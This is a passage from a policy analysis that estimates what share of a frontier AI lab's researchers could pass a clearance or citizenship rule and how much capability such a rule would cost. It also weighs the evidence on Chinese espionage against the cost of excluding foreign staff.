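The upper bound is too high because some US-born researchers have debts or drug problems that would keep them from getting a clearance. The lower bound assumes that officials would reject every naturalized applicant, but naturalized citizens with close family in China have won some of the disputed cases. The bounds are still useful because they give a range without requiring a guess about how officials would treat people like Lin, the naturalized researcher from Wuhan.

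### A lab with the central values

The next table replaces the invented numbers with the central values for origin and with the naturalization rates from the cohort model's young lab, where the median foreign-born researcher arrived eight years ago. The table uses the European rate for researchers from "other" countries.

| Origin | Staff | Citizens | Number of citizens | Cleared, lower bound | Cleared, upper bound |
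|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 350 | 100% | 350 | 333 | 350 |
| China | 300 | 13% | 39 | 0 | 39 |
| India | 120 | 4% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Europe | 80 | 15% | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Other | 150 | 15% | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **428** | **333** | **428** |

The upper bound happens to be almost the same as in the first example because this lab has 50 more US-born researchers and 52 fewer naturalized ones. The lower bound counts only the US-born, so it rises from 285 to 333.

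A single estimate requires a guess about what share of naturalized applicants would be cleared. If three-quarters of them would be, along with 95 percent of the US-born, the total is about 391 people, or 39 percent of the staff. The guess of three-quarters is lower than the usual approval rates because half of this lab's naturalized citizens are from China.

The 391 are researchers who would get a clearance if they applied. Some might object to working for the government or leave during the months of waiting. If one in ten did, the lab would have about 352 cleared researchers.

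Using the low and high values for the US-born share gives a wider range. The first column below also assumes that 8 percent of the foreign-born have naturalized, and the last assumes 20 percent. These are the low and high ends of the range for a young lab.

| Per 1,000 researchers | Fewest US-born | Central | Most US-born |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-born citizens | 190 | 350 | 500 |
| Naturalized citizens | 65 | 78 | 100 |
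| Non-citizens | 745 | 572 | 400 |
| Cleared, lower bound | 181 | 333 | 475 |
| Cleared, upper bound | 255 | 428 | 600 |

The share of researchers who could hold clearances may therefore be as low as 18 percent or as high as 60 percent. Either extreme would require several inputs to be at the ends of their ranges at once.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values, which give 39 percent.

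| Input | Low value | Clearable share | High value | Clearable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-born share of staff | 19% | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Naturalized share of the foreign-born | 8% | 37% | 20% | 43% |
| Naturalized citizens who would be cleared | 0% | 33% | 100% | 41% |
| US-born citizens who would be cleared | 90% | 37% | 98% | 40% |
| Chinese share, with the US-born share fixed | 15% | 39% | 50% | 39% |

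The result depends most on the US-born share. Moving that share from its low to its high value changes the result by 27 percentage points, while no other input changes it by more than 8 points.

Naturalization mattered more than birthplace in the opening example with 100 researchers. But that example assumed that the proxy's errors nearly cancel out and that at least a third of the foreign-born researchers are citizens, neither of which is likely at a young lab.

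The naturalization rate has a small effect here partly because its range is narrow. Each percentage point of naturalization adds about half a point to the clearable share, compared with 0.86 points for each percentage point of US-born staff. If an analyst didn't know whether a lab's foreign staff were young, the rate could be anywhere from 8 percent to the national average of about half, and the clearable share could range from 37 to 58 percent. The age of the foreign staff would then matter almost as much as the number of US-born staff.

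The share of researchers from China barely affects how many people could be cleared. If the US-born share stays at 35 percent, more researchers from China mean fewer from other foreign countries, and most people in both groups are non-citizens whom a clearance rule would exclude anyway. Raising the Chinese share from 15 to 50 percent changes the number cleared by only about five people in 1,000. Even if officials cleared half of the naturalized citizens born in China and 90 percent of those born elsewhere, the difference would be only about 13 people in 1,000.

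The share of researchers from China would matter much more if the government granted many Limited Access Authorizations, because Chinese citizens have almost no chance of getting one.

The extremes of 18 and 60 percent are unlikely if the errors in the inputs are independent. In that case, the separate effects in the table can be combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a range of about 24 to 53 percent. This range is probably too narrow, because the errors may well be related. For example, a lab that hires mostly people who have just earned American doctorates would probably have both a high foreign-born share and a low naturalization rate, and both would reduce the clearable share.

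### If all US persons could stay

A rule based on export controls would let permanent residents stay as well as citizens, so its effect depends on how many non-citizens have green cards and how many are on temporary visas. In Aiken and colleagues' survey of people with recent AI doctorates, 28 percent of the non-citizens working in the United States had green cards. At that rate, the young lab's 572 non-citizens would include 160 green-card holders and 412 visa holders.

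The table compares the young lab with an older one that has the same mix of origins. At the older lab, the median foreign-born researcher arrived fifteen years ago, and about 32 percent of the foreign-born researchers have naturalized. Of the non-citizens, 73 percent have green cards, which is the national rate among people with American computer science doctorates.

| Rule | Young lab | Older lab |
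|---|---|---|
| All US persons may stay | 588 | 879 |
| Only citizens may stay | 428 | 556 |
| Clearance required, three-quarters of naturalized citizens pass | 391 | 487 |
| Clearance required, no naturalized citizens pass | 333 | 333 |

Excluding non-citizens removes the most people at both labs. If three-quarters of the naturalized citizens pass the investigation, it removes another 37 people at the young lab and 69 at the older one. So the government's choice of which legal groups are eligible matters more than how strictly it investigates them.

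The older lab would lose 12 percent of its researchers under a rule allowing only US persons, but 44 percent under a citizens-only rule. Google's American teams may resemble this lab more than OpenAI's, Anthropic's or xAI's do. The two rules differ less for a young lab because fewer of its researchers have green cards.

The figure of 588 is sensitive to the green-card rate. In Corrigan and colleagues' data, 41 percent of the foreign doctorate holders who had graduated about three years earlier and were not yet citizens had green cards. At that rate, 663 of the young lab's researchers could stay. The calculation leaves out refugees and people with asylum who don't yet have green cards, but a lab probably has very few of them.

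At a lab with the central values, a letter like the one the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June 2026 would cut off about 41 percent of the research staff from the restricted models.

Immigration policy can increase a lab's talent while reducing the share of its staff who are US persons. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, recommends a special H-1B category for foreign AI researchers because the country has become more dependent on Chinese talent. Researchers who came under this category would start as foreign persons. If the young lab hired 100 of them and nobody left, its share of US persons would fall from 59 to 53 percent.

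### Published estimates

No one appears to have published an estimate of the share of a frontier lab's researchers who could be cleared. The nearest published figures cover broader groups and measure birthplace, citizenship or visa status. The last column shows the equivalent figure for the young lab, using central values.

| Source | Group | Published figure | Young lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Leading US-based AI researchers | 70% foreign-born or foreign-educated | 65% foreign-born |
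| Lawfare | Silicon Valley's college-educated tech workers | About 70% foreign-born | 65% foreign-born |
| Hu | Employed computer scientists with doctorates, 2019 | 59% foreign-born | 65% foreign-born |
| National Science Board | Computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates, 2023 | 29% non-citizens | 57% non-citizens |
| NCSES | New computing doctorates, 2024 | 61% on temporary visas | 41% on temporary visas |

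The estimates of the foreign-born share agree fairly well, considering how different the groups are, but the citizenship estimates don't. The young lab's non-citizen share is almost twice the National Science Board's figure, mainly because the national data include many people who immigrated decades ago.

The 57 percent non-citizen share would be typical of a staff made up almost entirely of recent graduates, since it falls within the 53 to 58 percent calculated earlier for visa holders among new computing doctorates who stay in the country. Most labs also employ people with longer careers, so the central estimate of the number of citizens is more likely to be too low than too high.

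Visa approvals at Anthropic are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Of the 219 H-1B approvals Rahman found, perhaps 180 were for computing jobs, judging by the company's applications. If a quarter of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, about 1,300 people, are research staff at American sites, the central values imply roughly 540 researchers on temporary visas, three times the number of computing approvals. Student visas and O-1s could account for the rest, since so many employees joined recently. If they don't, Anthropic has fewer visa holders than the young lab, or a smaller research staff than this calculation assumes.

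Both labs have the same foreign-born share, CSET's 70 percent, but that figure is a much better estimate of the share of researchers who couldn't be cleared at the young lab than at the older one. At the young lab, it is off by only 9 percentage points, because few of the foreign-born researchers are citizens and the investigation would exclude some of the citizens too. At the older lab, where about 51 percent couldn't be cleared, it is off by 19 points.

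### Why the range is so wide

The formula requires the number of researchers from each country at a particular lab who have become citizens and would be cleared, but the available evidence comes from different groups. Data on national origin come from conference authors, earlier company hires and a few lists of names. The naturalization rates come from everyone with an American science or engineering doctorate, and the approval rates come from people who chose jobs that required a clearance. Multiplying the three assumes that the lab's researchers resemble all of these groups.

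That assumption can be badly wrong even if each source is accurate. The cohort model predicts that about 12 of the young lab's 300 researchers from China are citizens if they all arrived between five and nine years ago, but 132 if they all arrived between 15 and 19 years ago. An analyst who knew exactly what share of researchers were Chinese and how fast Chinese graduates naturalize would still need the arrival dates to know which number was closer.

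The chance of approval probably also depends on how long someone has been a citizen. Long-time citizens tend to have more ties to the United States than recently naturalized ones, such as a spouse, children or a home there, and these count in their favor in an investigation. Two labs with the same number of naturalized citizens could therefore have quite different numbers who would be cleared.

Surveying researchers whose origins are already known would narrow the range considerably. For example, Sheehan and Zhuang could ask the Chinese researchers they traced when they arrived in the US and whether they had become citizens. The sample would be small, but it would link origin, time in the country and citizenship for the same people.

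The labs themselves could, with little effort, calculate the upper bound almost exactly by counting the citizenship answers on the federal forms that their research staff completed when hired. The count would miss people who naturalized later, but it would replace most of the estimates of origin and naturalization. It would not give the lower bound, because the form doesn't ask citizens where they were born.

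## Whether headcount measures the capability that would be lost

A lab that kept 40 percent of its researchers would probably keep less than 40 percent of its capability at first, because the departures would break up nearly every team and immigrants tend to produce more than their share of research. The loss would be smaller if the government restricted only part of the lab's work, and it would shrink as the lab hired replacements. AI now writes most of the code at some leading labs, but people still direct most of that work.

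### Teams and key people

With the central values, about 43 percent of a young lab's researchers are citizens. If the lab assigned its researchers to ten-person teams at random, the chance that a given team was all citizens would be 0.43¹⁰, or about 1 in 5,000. About 8 percent of teams would have at least seven citizens.

Most teams can manage without some of their members, so the number of people a team can't do without matters more than its headcount. Under a citizens-only rule, a team that depends on one person has a 43 percent chance of keeping that person. The chance of keeping everyone it depends on falls to 18 percent if there are two such people and 8 percent if there are three.

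These figures assume that the lab leaves its teams as they are. It could instead regroup its 430 citizens into 43 new teams, which would work well if they had the right mix of skills. Real teams also aren't formed at random. People recruit former classmates, so some teams are probably mostly Chinese and others mostly American. As a result, more teams would survive intact and more would disappear entirely than if people were assigned at random.

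A lab may depend heavily on a small core of researchers, which makes the loss harder to predict but not necessarily larger. Suppose a core of 100 people produces half the output of a lab with 1,000 researchers. The lab's citizens would account for about 35 percent of its output if 25 of the core were citizens, and about 50 percent if 60 were.

Meta's leaked list suggests that about three-quarters of such a core are immigrants. If 12 percent of those immigrants had naturalized, as at the young lab, 34 percent of the core would be citizens. If 32 percent had, as at the older lab, 49 percent would be. The higher rate is plausible because senior researchers have usually been in the country longer than the people they supervise. The core may therefore have about the same share of citizens as the rest of the staff, even if a larger share of it is foreign-born.

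Google's experience in 2026 shows what can happen when a lab loses prominent people. In June, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) described doubts about whether the company could stay at the forefront of AI. In August, four of Google's best-known researchers, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, left to found Discovery Loop, according to The Sequence, a newsletter. Le is from Vietnam and Vinyals is from Spain. An engineer told Fortune (2026) that month that the lab was having "a big internal debacle."

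Google still released its Gemini 4 models that autumn, so a large lab can evidently lose several famous researchers and keep producing frontier models, at least for a few months. But much of the work on Gemini 4 was probably complete before the four researchers left, and a clearance rule would remove hundreds of people at once.

### The productivity of immigrant researchers

The best data on how much immigrants contribute to American research come from patents. Bernstein, Diamond and colleagues (2022), in *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States*, linked patent records to a database covering more than 230 million Social Security numbers. Most Americans get a number in childhood, so an inventor who received one as an adult was probably an immigrant.

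In NBER's *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration*, Bernstein and colleagues found that immigrants were 16.5 percent of the inventors but produced 23.3 percent of the patents and 25.2 percent of the patents' market value. The average immigrant inventor therefore produced about 1.5 times as many patents as the average native inventor, and about 1.7 times as much patent value. When they also counted immigrants' effects on their collaborators, the immigrant share of innovation rose to 36 percent.

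These ratios can replace the assumption that everyone at a lab produces the same amount. The young lab's staff is 35 percent US-born and 65 percent foreign-born, and 7.8 percent of the staff are naturalized citizens. If an immigrant produces *r* times as much as a native, the citizens' share of output is:

**(35 + 7.8*r*) / (35 + 65*r*)**

| Measure of productivity | Immigrant's output relative to a native's | Citizens' share of the lab's output |
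|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1.0 | 43% |
| Number of patents | 1.5 | 35% |
| Market value of patents | 1.7 | 33% |
| Patents and effects on collaborators | 2.8 | 26% |

The last row is an extreme case. It credits immigrants with work that their American colleagues did partly thanks to them. The 36 percent figure also comes from a population in which only a sixth of inventors were immigrants.

The other rows could also exaggerate the difference. The patents cover every industry, whereas a frontier lab interviews immigrants and natives the same way and presumably rejects the less productive candidates from both groups, so the productivity gap within one lab may be small. A reasonable range for the citizens' share of output is therefore 35 to 43 percent, not counting any damage to teams.

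### What happens to the colleagues who remain

Researchers who lose close collaborators tend to do less well afterward. Resignations make this hard to measure, because people may quit when a project is already failing. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to study American inventors who died young, since their deaths had nothing to do with how the work was going.

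Eight years after such a death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4 percent less than they otherwise would have, and their citation-weighted patents were down 15 percent. Jaravel and colleagues ruled out general disruption at the employer as the main cause. The effect came from close-knit teams, whose members had become more productive through years of working together.

If every citizen at the young lab became 15 percent less productive, the lab would keep about 36 percent of its output instead of 43. The damage could be greater because a typical ten-person team would lose about six people at once. If each departure cut the output of those who remained by another 15 percent, they would produce 38 percent as much as before (0.85⁶). The study doesn't show that losses compound this way, and those who remained could offset some of the damage by working with one another.

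A bankruptcy is closer to a clearance rule in that it can break up a whole team. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye found that inventors who had relied on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents after a bankruptcy. However, former collaborators often moved to a new employer together, and those who did became more productive. A lab could limit its losses by keeping cleared colleagues together, but the researchers it had to dismiss could also move as a group, perhaps to a foreign competitor.

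How much capability a lab could keep by having departing researchers train their successors depends on what those researchers know. Helen Toner, who heads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the secrets of training models range from designs and training recipes to practical know-how, and that many fit in a few sentences. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, written for the consultancy Gladstone AI, claim that an expert could pass on some of these secrets in ten minutes and save the recipient billions of dollars.

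Toner and the Harrises warn about leaks, but a secret that a spy can learn in ten minutes is also easy for a departing researcher to teach a cleared colleague. If a lab's lead consists mostly of such secrets, theft is a greater threat than departures. The lab would lose more from departures and less from theft if its lead depended instead on skills that people develop by working together for years. Both kinds of knowledge clearly matter, but nobody outside the labs can measure how much each contributes.

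### Replacements and work that needs no clearance

A single lab could recruit from rivals to replace many of the people it lost. But if all the labs faced the same rule, they would compete for the same citizens. Suppose five labs each have 1,000 researchers, 430 of them citizens. Together they have 2,150 citizens, enough to staff two labs fully, and they would need 2,850 people from elsewhere to fill the remaining positions.

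The federal survey of people with American doctorates implies that about 20,800 citizens with computer science doctorates are employed in the United States, so the five labs would need the equivalent of 14 percent of them. Many of those people work in other areas of computing, and few have trained a frontier model. Educating new researchers takes years. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) argues that a more closed system would need major new investment to replace foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and finds little evidence of such investment.

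Output could fall by a smaller share than headcount, because researchers share a limited supply of chips, and when some leave, the others can run more experiments. If output rose with the square root of the number of researchers, a lab that kept 43 percent of its staff would keep about 65 percent of its output. The real relationship is unknown, but the freed chips would offset much of the loss at a lab that has more good ideas than chips to test them on.

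How many jobs the rule covers, and which ones, matters even more. At the young lab, about 390 of 1,000 researchers could hold clearances. If only 300 jobs required one, the lab could in principle fill them all from its current staff and keep everyone else. If 600 did, it would be about 210 people short. Even with 300 such jobs, the lab could lack qualified people who could be cleared if the jobs included training the largest models and most of its experts on training were foreign. Dividing the staff by clearance would also stop some colleagues from discussing their work with each other.

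Strict security would also slow the researchers who passed screening. Harris and Harris recommend detailed questions about family and travel, continuous monitoring of communications and, in some cases, inspections of personal phones and laptops. They would also prefer to build new facilities far from cities. They acknowledge that such measures slow research and that some researchers would refuse to move, but they expect many of the best to accept them because they see the work as a calling.

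### AI as a substitute for researchers

By 2026, AI was writing 75 percent of Google's new code, up from 25 percent in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Human developers review that code. By May 2026, AI was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic put into production, and each engineer's quarterly output had grown eightfold, according to PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*.

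With gains that large, the remaining 43 percent of the staff could write far more code than the whole staff did a few years ago. But competitors have similar tools, so if AI makes every researcher eight times as productive, a lab that loses 57 percent of its researchers still falls 57 percent behind an identical lab that loses none. AI narrows that gap only to the extent that it can do the work without researchers.

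So far, AI seldom does AI research without human help. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research as a whole, although it was automating some parts. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

That figure allows a rough estimate of how far AI could make up for lost staff. Suppose the full staff of the young lab makes 1,000 code changes a week, 880 of which need a person. If each of those 880 takes the same amount of human time, the 43 percent of staff who are citizens could handle about 380. Adding the 120 that AI makes alone gives about 500, so the lab would keep about half of its output instead of 43 percent. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the changes that need no human are probably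 the easiest, and code changes don't measure how well researchers choose what to try next.

This may be changing quickly. In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His claim doesn't necessarily contradict the October finding, since AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it much faster than before. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that some observers expect AI to take over AI research completely. A lab could then manage with very few researchers, but each person with access to its systems would be a greater security risk.

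### The case for excluding foreign staff

The strongest calls for exclusion concern China. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers and lab researchers, and concluded that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. They describe how Chinese security services pressure researchers through their families. The threats may start with a relative's medical care or career and escalate to confiscating property or imprisoning relatives. A senior researcher told them that "well over 50%" of frontier lab researchers were foreign-born, which fits the central estimate of 65 percent.

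Most of the sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check the claims. One former official reported hearing that Chinese students at Berkeley panicked during an internet outage because they had to check in with the authorities at set times. Another said that China had obtained unpublished Google research, in cases that are not public. The accounts may be true, but they don't show how often researchers give in to pressure.

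Harris and Harris also say that China puts pressure on American citizens of Chinese origin. If so, a citizens-only rule would leave some of the people at risk in place, while excluding British and Canadian researchers whom China has no obvious way to threaten. Instead of such a rule, Harris and Harris want faster and more thorough vetting, and a much larger program of Limited Access Authorizations so that foreign experts can take part.

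In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton and ten other Republican senators went further and asked the Energy Department to ban Chinese nationals from its national laboratories, which work on both nuclear weapons and AI. According to The Washington Times, they argued that the number of applicants can overwhelm the department's screeners, that vetting can't reliably identify members of the Chinese Communist Party, and that Beijing can compel even people with no ties to it. The last point is the most important, because an honest person can pass every check and be threatened later.

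The senators had less support for their further claim that Chinese nationals "will turn everything they know over to the CCP." The claim is a prediction about thousands of people, and the newspaper's account includes no recent case at the laboratories, though it mentions Chinese espionage there in the 1990s. In the most famous case from that period, prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling data, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. A ban on Chinese nationals would not have affected Lee, because he had become an American citizen.

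Overloaded screeners are also a reason to improve screening. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America's Research Labs Are Wide Open to Espionage* agrees that traditional methods can't handle the number of people to be vetted, but recommends using AI to vet them instead.

A company would lose far fewer researchers under a ban on Chinese nationals alone than under a clearance rule. At the young lab, the ban would exclude about 260 of 1,000, compared with about 570 under a citizens-only rule. Most of the evidence about espionage supports, at most, the ban on Chinese nationals.

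### Known thefts

ITIF (2025) calls insiders the most damaging channel for Chinese economic espionage. Toner describes four publicly known incidents at AI companies, and not all of them involved insiders. In one, Chinese companies used large numbers of accounts to collect a model's answers and train their own models on them, a technique called distillation.

| Target | What happened | Who was responsible |
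|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | An employee copied confidential files, many of them about AI chips | Linwei Ding, a Chinese national |
| OpenAI, 2023 | A hacker got into internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology | An outsider |
| Mercor, 2026 | Hackers took four terabytes of data from a supplier of training data | Outsiders |
| Anthropic, reported in 2026 | More than 24,000 accounts carried out over 16 million interactions | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax |

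Only the Google case involved a foreign employee. In January 2026, Ding became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Either a citizens-only rule or a ban on Chinese nationals would have kept him out. Close monitoring might also have stopped him, since he took large volumes of material over a long period.

Metz and Tan cite the OpenAI hack as a reason to think fears about Chinese nationals stealing secrets are "not unfounded." But the hacker broke in from outside, so the incident is not evidence about the company's Chinese employees. Distillation doesn't require an insider either, and Anthropic treats it as a breach of its terms of service.

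Insiders may have committed more thefts than the one that led to a conviction. A researcher who passes on an idea in conversation leaves no files for investigators to find, and companies may prefer to keep quiet about cases they discover. Accusations, however, can overstate the number of thefts. After 2018, prosecutors brought a series of high-profile cases against Chinese researchers in the United States, and many collapsed on further investigation, as the Carnegie Endowment notes. The number of thefts by foreign staff is therefore unknown.

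Excluding foreign employees is worthwhile only if the thefts it prevents would harm the country more than losing those researchers would. Suppose that in a given year a lab has a 30 percent chance of a serious theft by hackers and an independent 20 percent chance of one by foreign employees. The chance of at least one theft is 44 percent (1 − 0.7 × 0.8), and excluding all foreign employees would lower it to 30 percent. That reduction might justify losing many researchers if a single theft could erase the lab's lead, as Harris and Harris fear. If the chance of a theft by hackers were 90 percent, the same policy would lower the total only from 92 to 90 percent.

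### The case against excluding them

Metz and Tan report that Matt Sheehan argues the benefits of hiring Chinese talent far outweigh the risk of espionage. The high stay rate that he and Zhuang found among Chinese researchers supports part of this argument, because it suggests that excluding them would drive away people who would otherwise have spent their careers in the US. But the stay rate doesn't show how much these researchers contributed or whether any passed on secrets, so weighing the benefits against the risk is still a matter of judgment.

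Toner also wants to protect what she calls foreign nationals' enormous contributions to American AI, and her testimony likewise doesn't estimate their size. To address the risk from insiders, she asks Congress to consider removing legal barriers that discourage companies from vetting and monitoring staff intensively, and contrasts this "scalpel" with a "sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures." In practice, her position and that of Harris and Harris are closer to each other than either is to Cotton's.

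Whether exclusion would help China depends on where the excluded researchers went. Some would move to American universities or to companies outside the rule, and others might go to Europe or Canada. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that China uses incentives and coercion to bring AI researchers back, and that American policies that repelled foreign talent have helped China. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the National Defense University, says that researchers who return or cooperate from a distance strengthen China's own technology and help it get around export controls. Moonshot AI, whose founder returned to China from the United States, is among the companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation.

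The United States made this mistake with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist sympathies. The government held him in the country for five years, then let him leave for China, where he led the development of Chinese missiles. Few researchers are as important as Qian was, and most people who lost their jobs at a lab would have better options than he did.

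Dismissing foreign nationals who already work at a lab would not remove what they know. A ban on hiring more of them would keep later secrets from people who had not yet joined, but dismissing current staff would send hundreds of people who know the lab's methods to other employers. Some of those employers would be in China, so the methods could get there without theft.
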